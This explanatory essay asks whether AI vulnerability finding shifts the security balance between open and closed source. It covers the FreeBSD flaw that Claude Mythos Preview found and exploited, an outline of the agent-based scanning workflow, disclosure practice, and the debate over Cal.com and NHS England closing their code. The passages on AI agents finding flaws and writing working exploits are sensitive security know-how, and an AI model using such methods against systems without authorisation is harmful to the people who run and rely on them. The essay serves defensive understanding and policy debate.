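# Does AI bug-finding change the security case for open source?

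## How software flaws are found, reported and fixed, and what AI tools do

Programmers write software as source code, text that people can read. A compiler turns that text into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Software is open source if anyone may read, change and redistribute its source code. The operating systems Linux and FreeBSD are open source, and so is much of the software behind the web. Companies that make closed-source software keep its source code private.

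Large programs contain mistakes, whether they are open or closed source. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, cites a rule of thumb of one bug per 35 lines of code. Many bugs are only a nuisance, but some are vulnerabilities, which an attacker can use to break a security rule, such as one that stops users from reading each other's files. People have argued for decades over whether publishing source code helps attackers find vulnerabilities more than it helps defenders remove them. AI systems now find vulnerabilities by the thousand, which has reopened the argument.

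### What an attacker can inspect

The debate often sets "open" against "closed", but closed software reaches the world in two quite different ways.

An attacker can download an open source project's code, the history of every change to it, and usually the developers' discussions. The attacker can then build a private copy and test attacks on it for as long as they like without anyone noticing.

A company that sells a program such as Windows ships the binary and withholds the source code. Attackers can still reverse engineer the program by running it privately, watching what it does in memory, and working backwards from the machine instructions to something resembling the original code. This takes more effort than reading source code because the compiler removes most of the names and all of the comments that explained the program.

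A hosted service, such as webmail, runs on its owner's machines. Outsiders have neither its source code nor its binary, so they can only send requests and study the responses. The owner can record, slow down or block any of these requests.

Real systems don't always fit these categories neatly. Ghost, a program for publishing websites, is open source, so attackers can read the software behind a Ghost site even though the site itself is a remote service. Companies can also read their own closed code. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) lists sixteen vulnerabilities that the company's engineers found in Windows by running an AI system over its closed source code.

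### One vulnerability from beginning to end

On 3 November 2008, FreeBSD's developers added code that lets a file server check the identity of its clients. One function copied part of each incoming message into a 128-byte area of memory. Header fields filled the first 32 bytes, leaving 96 for the sender's credentials. Those could be up to 400 bytes long, and the function did not check their length before copying them. An attacker could therefore send a message that overwrote up to 304 bytes of neighboring memory, enough to take control of the machine. The credential fields the server needs take up only 36 bytes, so a legitimate client would never have triggered the overflow.

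Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in the public code of the FreeBSD operating system. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model spent several hours on hundreds of files from the core of FreeBSD, found a seventeen-year-old flaw, and wrote a working exploit with no human help after the opening request. Until then the flaw had been a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know of. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers. Newer models, such as Mythos 5, have followed.

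The research group Epoch AI points out that writing an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability, is a separate skill from finding the flaw. This exploit sends six requests, which together add the attacker's key to the list of keys that open the administrator's account. Other flaws are harder to exploit. Mythos Preview also found ways to corrupt the Linux kernel's memory over a network, but several thousand scans produced no remote exploit, because Linux has further layers of defense.

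Carlini sent his report to FreeBSD on 19 March 2026, and the developers acknowledged it the same day. His email, which is part of Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, had a working attack attached. He had checked the result on a fresh machine but still worried that he had missed something, because "this feels like something that would have been caught".

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it only after a fix or an agreed delay. In this case the delay was short. A FreeBSD developer wrote the fix on 24 March, adding a check that the copy will fit, as FreeBSD's *rpcsec_gss* (2026) describes. The same day, the project reserved the number CVE-2026-4747 for the flaw in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard public list of known flaws, which the American nonprofit MITRE runs. MITRE's entry, *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation*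 (2026), appeared on 26 March, along with the fix, corrected versions of the system and a public warning.

From then on the flaw was an N-day, meaning it was public and had a fix but was still present on every machine whose owner had not updated. There was no workaround, so each owner had to install the new version and restart the computer (FreeBSD, 2026). FreeBSD could not do this for them. Anthropic outlined the flaw on 7 April and released the full report on 2 June.

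After a flaw is introduced, it has to be discovered, reported and fixed, and the fix has to be released and installed. The process can be delayed between any two of these steps. Linux developers fix the core of the system, but separate organizations package it into the distributions that people install, and release those. On 23 March 2026 the security company Theori reported a Linux flaw known as Copy Fail, which it had found partly with AI. Linux developers had a fix on 1 April. When the flaw became public on 29 April, some major distributions had still not shipped that fix, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*.

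The process often fails at installation. Carlini also used Claude to find a serious flaw in Ghost, which Ghost (2026) fixed in February in version 6.19.1. ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026) reports that by late May attackers had used the flaw to plant malicious code on more than 700 websites. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts a flaw as "patched" once the maintainers (the people responsible for an open-source project, often unpaid) have released a fix, and warns that many users may not have installed it. Hosted services largely avoid this problem because the owner can install the fix for all users. Schryen notes that a patch is itself new code and can introduce new vulnerabilities.

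Policies differ on how long a finder should wait for a fix before publishing a flaw. Anthropic has worked to a 90-day deadline. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts this to 30 days for the two most serious grades and 45 days for the rest, with extensions for maintainers who are making progress. After a fix comes out, the company generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to update. OpenAI sets no deadline by default. A deadline puts pressure on vendors that would rather do nothing, but a flaw in an overloaded project may be published before anyone has fixed it.

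### Two old maxims

Long before AI entered the picture, each camp in the argument over openness leaned on sayings, and two of them still turn up constantly.

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. In its modern form, the principle is that the security of a cryptographic system must rest on its keys alone, and its designers should treat everything else as public knowledge (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*). Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The reasoning is that any secret may leak, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. A key can be changed in a moment, unlike the design of an operating system.

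Under Kerckhoffs's rule, designers should build a system that would stay secure even if its design were published. People often cite him as recommending publication, but his rule leaves that question open. It also concerns systems that have no flaws and depend only on a secret key, whereas the debate over open source is about programs with undiscovered flaws.

The other maxim comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who studied how Linux got built and wrote in the late 1990s: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The line appears in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. His longer version in the same chapter is that, with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, corrected Raymond by pointing out that these need not be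 the same person, and added that "finding it is the bigger challenge".

Elias Levy's well-known reply, quoted by Schryen, was "Sure, the source code is available. But is anyone reading it?" The FreeBSD flaw supports Levy's point. Raymond was mainly describing bugs that users run into, and more users do run into more bugs. But ordinary users, however many there are, won't run into a vulnerability that only a deliberately malformed message can trigger. Someone has to look for it, and for seventeen years either nobody looked at that function closely enough or nobody who did told FreeBSD.

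### Finding bugs before AI

The oldest way to find flaws is for an expert to read the code and think about how to abuse it. This can uncover any sort of flaw, but experts are scarce and programs can run to millions of lines.

Static analysis tools check code for known bad patterns without running it. They work well when the whole mistake fits the pattern, but less well when its parts are far apart in the code. In one Windows flaw that Microsoft describes, a function released its reference to a piece of memory and then used that memory again, which is a standard type of error. A branch and several checks between the two steps hid the connection. The best clue was in a different part of the code, where programmers had written the same operation in the right order.

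Fuzzing, by contrast, tests a program without trying to understand its code. A fuzzer runs the program on millions of randomly generated inputs and checks for crashes. It needs no expert once it is running, and it has become a routine part of defense. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes a large number of open-source projects. Setup takes work because someone has to write a harness, a small program that feeds the inputs to the code under test. Language models first helped with tasks like this. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, agents can now write the harness, run the fuzzer, interpret the crashes and propose fixes. Google (2024) had already warned that developers had long struggled to find time to fix bugs as fast as fuzzers found them.

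Random inputs have a blind spot, and a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in existence, shows where it lies. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture. The number 65,535 in that table means that no slice owns the block. Real videos use a handful of slices per frame. An attacker can build a frame with 65,536 of them, and since the count starts at zero, the last one gets the number 65,535. The program then takes an empty position for part of that slice and writes outside its own memory. The chance of a fuzzer stumbling on such a frame is tiny, but a reader who notices the clash of numbers can construct one on purpose. Mythos Preview found the flaw sixteen years after a rewrite of the code had made it dangerous. (Only mildly dangerous, as it happens: Carlini and colleagues doubt that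 anyone could turn it into a working attack.)

### How an AI search works

An AI search reads code as an expert would and repeats the process many times, as a fuzzer does. Carlini and colleagues described a surprisingly simple procedure for this in April 2026.

The researchers start by putting the program and its source code in a container, an environment isolated from the internet. The model ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet or handles logins gets a 5. The researchers then launch many agents, each a copy of the model that can run commands, see the results and decide what to do next. Each agent gets a different file to focus on, starting with the highest-ranked, so that they do not all find the same bug. The instruction amounts to "please find a security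 vulnerability in this program."

The agent reads the code and guesses what might go wrong. It then runs the program to test the guess, adding diagnostic code or using a debugger where that helps, and repeats these steps as needed. In the end, it either reports that it found nothing or writes up a bug with an input that demonstrates it. A fresh agent then judges whether each reported bug is real and interesting, which filters out real flaws that would affect almost nobody. People check most of the serious findings before they go to a maintainer.

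A single run proves little. The team did about a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD alone. The same method works on a binary once the model reconstructs approximate source code from it.

Microsoft's system, codenamed MDASH, is the other prominent example. It divides the work among more than 100 specialized agents that run on several AI models. Some agents look for flaws, others produce arguments for and against each candidate, and a last group tries to trigger the remaining candidates. Microsoft's own smaller model, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, now handles up to 90% of the tasks. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains OSS-CRS, a free framework for running such systems, which outsiders can build on.

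These workflows separate finding from checking because, as OpenSSF (2026) warns developers, an agent that tries to do both at once often dismisses real vulnerabilities. OpenSSF also advises running the AI repeatedly, since each run misses flaws that another will catch, and turning every fixed flaw into a permanent test or fuzzing harness so that it cannot return unnoticed.

How far anyone can trust the results depends on the type of flaw. The FreeBSD and FFmpeg bugs are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. They are common in C and C++, languages that leave memory management largely to the programmer. A tool called AddressSanitizer can monitor each memory access while a program runs and stop the program at the first illegal one. If an agent supplies an input that triggers the tool, the bug is real, and no one has to check the agent's reasoning. Anthropic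 sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that an earlier model had found and confirmed in this way, and all were genuine.

There is no such test for logic errors, where the program runs as written but the code doesn't do what it should. Rocket.Chat, an open-source messaging server, had a logic error that let outsiders skip the login and gain an administrator's powers, one of the critical findings on Anthropic's dashboard. Exploiting a flaw like this doesn't crash the program, so a fuzzer can't distinguish it from a normal login. Telling the two apart requires an understanding of what a login is for. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview is good at working out what code is meant to do, but they acknowledge that their near-perfect method of checking its reports doesn't work for logic errors. They concentrated on memory errors partly because those are easy to verify, so the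 spotless record with Firefox doesn't show how often an AI system is right about logic errors.

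## The case that public source code now favours attackers

Attackers can run the kind of search that Carlini and colleagues described, and an open-source project gives them everything they need to start. Some people in the software industry think this settles the old debate between openness and secrecy in favor of secrecy. The scheduling company Cal.com acted on that view when it closed its code on 14 April 2026. Its chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, wrote "Open source is dead" in a post the next day, which FOSS Force quotes in *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree*.

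The argument has four premises:

1. An attacker needs one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all.
2. Finding flaws used to take scarce experts, so most code escaped serious attention.
3. AI makes that attention cheap for anyone.
4. Hiding the code raises the attacker's costs but not the owner's.

It follows that owners who can keep their code private should do so.

The point that attackers need only one flaw is much older than AI. Hoepman and Jacobs (2008), in *Increased security through open source*, favor publishing code, but they begin with the case against it. Besides this advantage for attackers, they list the worry that source code will still contain bugs however hard anyone tests it. They also share Levy's doubt that anyone qualified will read the code, whereas attackers "most surely will".

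Hoepman and Jacobs define a system's security as the number and severity of its flaws, and its exposure as the likelihood of a successful attack. Publishing code adds no flaws, so security stays the same, but exposure rises at first because the existing flaws become easier to see. They expected this period of higher exposure to be short, since readers would find and fix the flaws. But a project whose flaws nobody has found is still in that period, even after many years in the open, and AI makes that period more dangerous.

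One flaw isn't always enough for an attacker, as Mythos Preview's failed attempts on Linux showed. The flaw has to give the attacker useful access, though in a web service that holds customer data, one mistake in the login code may be enough.

Until recently, most software never faced a capable attacker. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, argues in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that "a scarcity of elite attention" protected it. Experts would put up with learning how a browser draws fonts because browsers are valuable, high-status targets. They had little reason to do the same for duller programs, such as software for booking meetings.

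Ptacek expects that a large share of important vulnerability research will soon consist of pointing an agent at a source tree and typing "find me zero days" (quoted in Willison 2026). Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, thinks language models are already as good as almost any security researcher, and notes that maintainers and attackers can both run them. Discourse (2026), which makes open-source forum software, estimates that a full scan of its code costs about $2,000 at retail prices, or around $50 on a $200-a-month subscription.

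Cheap scanning alone doesn't favor attackers, since defenders pay the same prices. Readers of Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* suggested two reasons why attackers might still benefit more. One is that attackers can tolerate an AI's mistakes more easily, because a failed attack does them little harm, while a mistaken fix can lose data or open a new hole. The other is that defenders have to scan everything again whenever a better model comes out, and finish before an attacker does.

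All of this is true of closed software too, but hiding code makes an outsider's work harder without making the owner's own scans harder. The outsider has to work from the binary, with AI's help, or, for a hosted service, from its responses alone. Cal.com quoted Huzaifa Ahmad, the head of a company that runs automated attack tests, as saying that open-source applications are "5-10x easier to exploit". That is a vendor's estimate, but the British government, which urges departments to keep publishing code, also accepts in its May 2026 guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, that source access speeds up attackers' analysis and that AI may increase the advantage. It considers the gain "usually incremental" compared with how quickly the owner fixes flaws.

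### Cal.com closes its code

Cal.com's software lets people share their free hours so others can book meetings. Its code was public for five years. According to Mann in *Cal.com*, it used the AGPL, an open-source license, with a separate commercial license for enterprise features.

Cal.com had reason to worry about security by the time it closed its source code. GCVE's *Cal.com has an Authentication Bypass via Unvalidated Email in Custom JWT Callback* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker take over any user's account by supplying that user's email address in a session update. Cal.com fixed it in January, and American officials had recorded no attacks that used it. According to WhyOps, Gecko Security published further account-takeover flaws that month, which its AI had found in Cal.com's hosted service. On 13 April, Ahmad argued on Cal.com's blog that *AI Is Finding Critical Vulnerabilities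 Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*. The company announced the closure a day later.

Cal.com took its production code private and released a separate version, Cal.diy, under the permissive MIT license. Cal.diy covers personal scheduling, including calendar connections and video calls. It lacks team and organization accounts, single sign-on, automated workflows, routing forms and the analytics dashboard, according to It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"*. Cal.diy's documentation recommends it only for "personal, non-production use" and directs businesses to the paid product.

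In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet gave one reason for the decision, the security of customer data. "Being open source is increasingly like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault," he wrote. He told the news site ZDNet that "100x more hackers" were now studying the blueprint, but gave no source for the figure. His main example was a 27-year-old flaw in "the BSD kernel" for which AI had written working exploits within hours. He seems to have merged two findings. It's FOSS points out that the 27-year-old flaw was in OpenBSD, while the exploit sounds like the one for FreeBSD. People download and run both systems themselves, so neither is much like Cal.com's service.

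He also complained that several startups now sell AI security scans and each "surfaces different vulnerabilities", so Cal.com had no "single, reliable source of truth" about whether its code was secure. Because the results differ, a clean result from one scanner proves little. One likely reason for the differences is that flaws such as the January account takeover are logic errors, for which there is no equivalent of AddressSanitizer.

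Different scanners report different flaws in the same code, whether or not it is public. This strengthens the old argument that an attacker needs to find only one flaw. To be safe, the owner has to run every scanner and deal with everything they report, while an attacker needs only one scanner that catches something the owner missed.

### Can't the owner run the same scanners?

This was the most common response to the announcement, and Discourse has shown that it can work. Its system checks hundreds of controllers, the parts of the program that handle incoming requests, for flaws. Staff see a suspected flaw only after an agent has written a test that demonstrates it on a working copy of Discourse. One monthly release fixed 50 security issues that these scans had found.

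The tests partly answer Pumfleet's complaint, because a flaw that an agent can demonstrate is real no matter which scanner reported it, but they can't show that no flaws remain.

One reply on Cal.com's side is that attackers may have a better model than the owner. *Is open source more secure at the current level of AI?* (Rose, 2026) lists this among the risks to open-source projects, along with releasing code that no AI has checked and accepting contributions in which someone has used AI to hide a flaw. Pumfleet raised the same worry on stage in May, in a conversation transcribed in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (apenwarr, 2026). He said he had no access to Mythos, and so no good way to prepare for a system that might be able to break his code. The other speaker, the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, called Anthropic's restrictions a "gift" because they gave defenders time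 to fix flaws before criminals had the tool. That extra time is most useful to the defenders Anthropic selected and to people who rely on their software.

The other reply is that somebody on staff has to review 50 fixes and release them without breaking anything. "We want to be a scheduling company, not a cybersecurity company," Pumfleet told ZDNet. Slashdot's readers were unimpressed, and reasonably so, since a company that stores customers' bookings has to protect them. Still, a small team with a backlog of unfixed flaws benefits if attackers take longer to find them. Cal.com did have such a backlog. *Open Source Isn't Dead* (2026), by Strix, a maker of AI attack-testing tools, mentions flaws that Strix had reported to Cal.com in the preceding weeks and that were still unpatched.

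The objection is also weaker than its supporters suggest. Cal.com can scan its private code just as Discourse scans its public code. It gives up scanning by other people. Strix, which sells security testing by AI agents, argues that this loss is serious and the gain small, because its agents find flaws in running services without seeing source code, and attackers' agents can do the same. But if Strix is right about its agents, friendly outsiders can also keep testing Cal.com, so the company loses less of their help than Strix implies.

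Discourse adds that a web application sends much of its code to every visitor's browser, where anyone can read it. This limits how much closing the source can hide, but the rest of the code stays on the server. Cal.com's January flaw was in server code. An outsider could have found it by experimenting with session updates, but someone with the source code could have read the line that accepted the email address without verifying it.

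### The copies that remain

Closing a project doesn't delete the copies people have already made. Cal.com's old code is still in circulation, and Cal.diy is public by design. Pumfleet responds that the production code has "significantly diverged", with major rewrites of the systems that handle logins and data. An attacker who studies an old copy may find flaws that no longer exist, and the copy becomes less useful as Cal.com changes its code in private.

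This is a good answer, but it weakens his original case. It's FOSS understood him to mean that the public and production versions had already diverged before the announcement. If so, the public code was already out of date, and closing it removed less of the danger than he suggested.

### Was security the real reason?

Many critics think AI gave Cal.com an excuse. It's FOSS wondered whether AI was "the perfect scapegoat", and FOSS Force thought Cal.diy looked like crippleware, software with the useful parts removed to sell the full version. Discourse doesn't accuse Cal.com of bad faith, but suspects that business pressures mattered more. Competitors can copy open code and undercut its author, users argue with decisions, and investors ask why the company is giving its product away. The software companies Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis had already tightened their licenses between 2021 and 2024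 to protect their revenue, according to Sacra's *Cal.com alienating its developer community*.

Some evidence suggests that Cal.com's security concern was genuine. FOSS Force observes that companies in this position usually choose a license that lets people read the code but not redistribute it. That would have protected Cal.com's sales, yet the company hid the code altogether, which makes more sense if it feared readers. Closing the code also removed a source of sales. According to Sacra, engineers used to try the free version and then ask their employers to buy the paid one. Strix, which had worked with the team and disagreed with the decision, believed the security concern was genuine. Cal.com probably had both commercial and security motives, but they don't affect whether hidden code is harder to attack.

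### Who followed

Cal.com's other founder, Peer Richelsen, advised making at least the sensitive parts of every open-source application private, according to rentierdigital's *Open Source Died Yesterday. AI Killed It. What Replaces It Is Worse*. The largest organization to do something similar was NHS England, which runs England's public health service. On 29 April it told its teams to make their public repositories private by 11 May. Its internal guidance, quoted in mHealthSpot's *NHS closes hundreds of open source repositories over AI security fears*, cited AI models capable of "large-scale code ingestion, inference, and reasoning" and named Mythos as a concern. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026) traces the decision to flaws reported by partners in Anthropic's restricted-access program.

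NHS England presented the measure as temporary. Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, found no sign of a reversal by late November. About a third of the repositories had gone since May, at least 152 of them since the start of September. (Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for public code.)

The argument is much weaker for the NHS than for Cal.com. Terence Eden, who used to work on open-source policy for the health service, wrote in his blog post *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) that most of the repositories held data sets, guidance, research tools and similar material, none of which could realistically lead to a security incident. He had also helped to back up every repository before the deadline. List (2026) reports in *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* that a separate volunteer archive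 holds code that various British government bodies have withdrawn. Unlike Cal.com's old code, a copy of a program that nobody is rewriting doesn't go out of date.

The British government's guidance allows departments to close code if they can name the attacker, explain what publication adds and show a realistic path to harm. A blanket order closes code without that assessment. Other public bodies have opened their code instead. In September, the housing ministry published the code of the live system that manages data for its Homes for Ukraine program (Stevens, 2026, *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source*). Discourse has also said it will stay open. In May, Pumfleet was still defending Cal.com's decision to close its code, though he has said he hopes to reopen it one day.

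### Where hiding code helps most

The security writer Bruce Schneier reached a similar view of the threat in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, a week before Cal.com's announcement. He expects attackers to target open-source software most, including the open-source libraries inside commercial products, because flaws are easier to find in source code. Cal.com's service is built on Next.js, a public web framework, so closing the company's own repository does not hide the framework's code.

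But Schneier doesn't expect closed commercial software to stay safe for long, because he thinks AI will soon find flaws by analyzing a copy of the shipped product. He expects what he calls instant software, programs that an AI writes on demand for one person or organization, to be harder to attack. Outsiders generally have no copy to analyze, and if the user deletes the program after a day, its flaws disappear with it. Instant software loses this advantage if people upload it to shared libraries, where attackers can download it.

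Hiding source code helps most when attackers can't get the binary either. The argument is therefore strongest for a hosted service with a small team, especially one that stores sensitive data, changes its code often and gets few useful security reports from outsiders. Cal.com meets most of these conditions, although the reports from Gecko and Strix suggest that it had more outside help than many companies its size, and so more to lose by hiding its code. The time it gains is useful only if it spends that time fixing flaws.

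The argument for closing source code applies least well to operating systems and libraries that run on millions of machines. Their developers have to give everyone a binary, and old copies of the source are widely available. If FreeBSD closed its source, attackers could still study both, but the companies that depend on it could no longer check or repair new versions themselves.

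## The case that public source code still favours defenders

The companies that depend on FreeBSD can check and repair it because its code is public. More generally, supporters of openness argue that outsiders can find and fix flaws without the owner's consent, that developers take more care over code that strangers will read, that secrecy hides little from an attacker who has the binary, and that a program's many users can share the cost of auditing it. Hoepman and Jacobs made all of these points except the one about cost, long before AI could audit code.

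### Exposure, and knowing about it

Hoepman and Jacobs accept that publishing code raises a system's exposure at first. But they think closed software makes it hard for users to tell how exposed they are. Suppose a company sells a program without its source code and nobody reports any flaws. Its customers will assume that an attack is unlikely to succeed. Meanwhile, attackers reverse-engineer the binary, and some keep the flaws they find secret so that nobody patches them. The program's actual exposure rises toward the level it would have had if the code had been public from the start, while customers still believe it is low.

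When source code is public, users can read it, hire a reviewer they choose, or compare the conclusions of several reviewers. Independent evaluations of closed products exist, but they are expensive and therefore rare, and each covers a single version.

Hoepman and Jacobs acknowledge that knowing about exposure doesn't reduce it. They expect exposure to fall later, as users write patches and developers use better tools. They call this a "conviction" and don't measure how long the fall takes to arrive. They also limit the claim to general-purpose computers, because people often can't easily update the software in embedded devices.

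AI makes it much more realistic for users to assess their own exposure. Few customers in 2008 could have paid experts to review a whole program. Many can now afford an AI scan, though a single scan is only a rough guide.

### Repairs without the owner's consent

Only the producer of a closed program can release a patch for it. If the producer has gone out of business or lost interest, as Microsoft had with Windows NT Server 4.0, the flaws stay unpatched. Hoepman and Jacobs conclude that secrecy hurts defenders more than attackers, who can still find the weaknesses. With public code, users can write the patch themselves and share it.

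Banks tend to use the same open-source components, often in the same old versions. The Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA* (2026) describes a pilot in which five banks, including Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, worked with the software company Moderne. Moderne added security fixes to old versions of four widely used Java frameworks, and three banks checked that they could install the fixed versions through their normal systems. If the original project can't take a fix, the OSERA alliance keeps its own public copy of the code with the fix included. The banks could not have done this with a closed library unless its vendor agreed.

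Outsiders don't need permission to look for flaws in public source code. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, though it knew of fixes for only 629 of them.

Hoepman and Jacobs expected different users to find different bugs, so more readers would mean more bugs removed. AI may weaken this effect, because people running the same model probably find fewer distinct flaws than the same number of people each reading the code in their own way. Torvalds said in May that Linux's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

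### Careful developers and leaky secrets

Hoepman and Jacobs also think that publishing source code gives developers a reason to write clean code and test it properly, because anyone can see sloppy work and the developers lose credibility for it. Their example is Diebold, a maker of voting machines. When some of its private code leaked, researchers found terrible programming errors and security holes in it.

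The Diebold case shows that hidden code can be very bad, but not that public code is usually better. FreeBSD's code was public, and its developers still left out a length check. The prospect of public scrutiny gave them only a weak incentive to be careful, because they could reasonably expect that nobody would study that function. AI should strengthen that incentive, since developers can now assume that a capable reader will go through every file.

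Hoepman and Jacobs argue that secrecy protects little, because source code tends to leak and attackers can find flaws fairly quickly with tools for examining binaries. But one of their examples weakens their argument. After part of the Windows NT source code leaked, someone published an exploit based on it within days. Attackers already had the Windows binary, so the source code must have made their work easier.

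AI models can now do much of the work of analysing a binary. The closer they come to making binaries as easy to analyse as source code, the less an owner gains by hiding the source, and the owner still loses the fixes that outsiders might have contributed. This argument doesn't apply to the hidden parts of a hosted service.

### Security as a spending contest

On 14 April 2026, the day Cal.com closed its code, the writer Drew Breunig offered a new argument for openness in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. He started from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which AI models tried to take over a simulated corporate network. The attack had 32 steps and would have taken a person about 20 hours. Only Mythos Preview finished it, in three of its ten attempts.

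Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that its users pay for, which cost about $12,500 for Mythos Preview. The models kept making progress up to that limit. Breunig reasoned that if spending more always leads to more exploits, a defender has "to spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend exploiting them". He compared this to proof of work, in which cryptocurrency miners compete by doing the most computation.

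Popular open-source projects should do well in such a contest because, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out, all of a library's users share the benefit of the tokens spent on securing it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has suggested having AI write private replacements for simple library functions. If 1,000 companies did that and each spent $5,000 auditing its own version, each version would get $5,000 worth of scrutiny. If they all kept using one public library and spent the same money auditing that, it could get $5 million worth.

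But Breunig pointed out that attackers will spend more too, because a flaw in the shared library gives them a way into 1,000 companies. If their spending grows as fast as the pooled budget, the defenders are no further ahead. Pooling helps most if defenders cooperate better than attackers do. It seems plausible that they do, because companies can all use the results of one audit, while rival criminal groups have reasons to hide what they find and so repeat each other's searches.

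The savings also come more from wide use than from public code. Microsoft can spend some of the money it collects from millions of Windows customers on scanning code they never see. Public code lets customers organize an audit themselves if the owner does too little.

The evidence for the spending contest is indirect, since attacking a simulated network is a different task from searching a library for unknown flaws. However, later results from the same test fit Breunig's premise. Crosley reports in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that by July four publicly released closed models had finished the attack, the best in seven of ten attempts, and that larger token budgets still brought more progress.

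The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, thinks the comparison with proof of work is wrong. Enough computation is guaranteed to solve a proof-of-work puzzle, but a model that keeps searching the same code eventually stops producing new ideas, and then its intelligence limits what it can find. His example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. To find it, a model has to recognise that a missing check, an arithmetic overflow and a supposedly impossible branch combine into one bug. The weaker models he tried sometimes reported one of these pieces but never identified how they fit together.

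If antirez is right, whoever gets the better model first will win, and a large budget for an older model won't make up the difference. Open-source projects would then need early access to the best models as well as money, and some have received both.

### The audits that open projects have received

Anthropic first shared its Mythos Preview model through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including the Linux Foundation, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Google and Apple. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also donated $2.5 million to OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

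From the start, Glasswing let partners scan their own products as well as open-source code. By late May, about 50 of them had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Closed software therefore got much of the benefit.

Anthropic also ran its own scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By the time of the update, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated the severity of 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these 6,202. About 91% of those checked were real, and 62% deserved a high or critical rating. One flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity, and so run a fake bank site that looked genuine.

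By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 suspected flaws and had been able to review only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). OSS Scanner, the free service it launched that month, sends the model's reports directly to maintainers who ask for them, without human review. A project gets a full scan when it joins and further scans from time to time, and its maintainers can specify which inputs to treat as untrusted and how to rate severity. Anthropic sets no deadline for publishing a flaw found this way unless it later confirms the flaw through its ordinary disclosure process.

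Skipping the review seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that professional testers checked 97 serious findings that an early version made in 48 projects. Only one was invalid, and 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose encryption software much of the internet uses, told her that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially liked reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them right away.

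In March, seven organizations including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave another $12.5 million for open-source security (Linux Foundation, 2026). In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund to patch widely used projects, automate that work and make software resistant to whole classes of attack (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). That fund, like most of the Glasswing commitment, consists of credits for Anthropic's models. Maintainers can use the credits to find flaws and draft patches, but not to hire people.

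Anthropic expects defenders to come out ahead eventually. In its May update, it predicts that models like Mythos will let developers catch bugs before they release their software, and that hacking will become much less common. Before then, it expects a risky period in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. Zemlin (2026), who heads the Linux Foundation, takes the same view in *Introducing Project Glasswing*, and wrote in April that the "most dangerous period" had already begun.

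Like Hoepman and Jacobs, Anthropic predicts early harm and later benefit, but from better AI models, which it sells, rather than from publishing code. Closed software would benefit from better models too. Máirín Duffy, an engineer at the open-source company Red Hat, makes the stronger claim that open source will end up safer than closed software, though she told Infosecurity Magazine that this depends on fixing bugs as fast as AI finds them.

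### Who pays, and for which projects?

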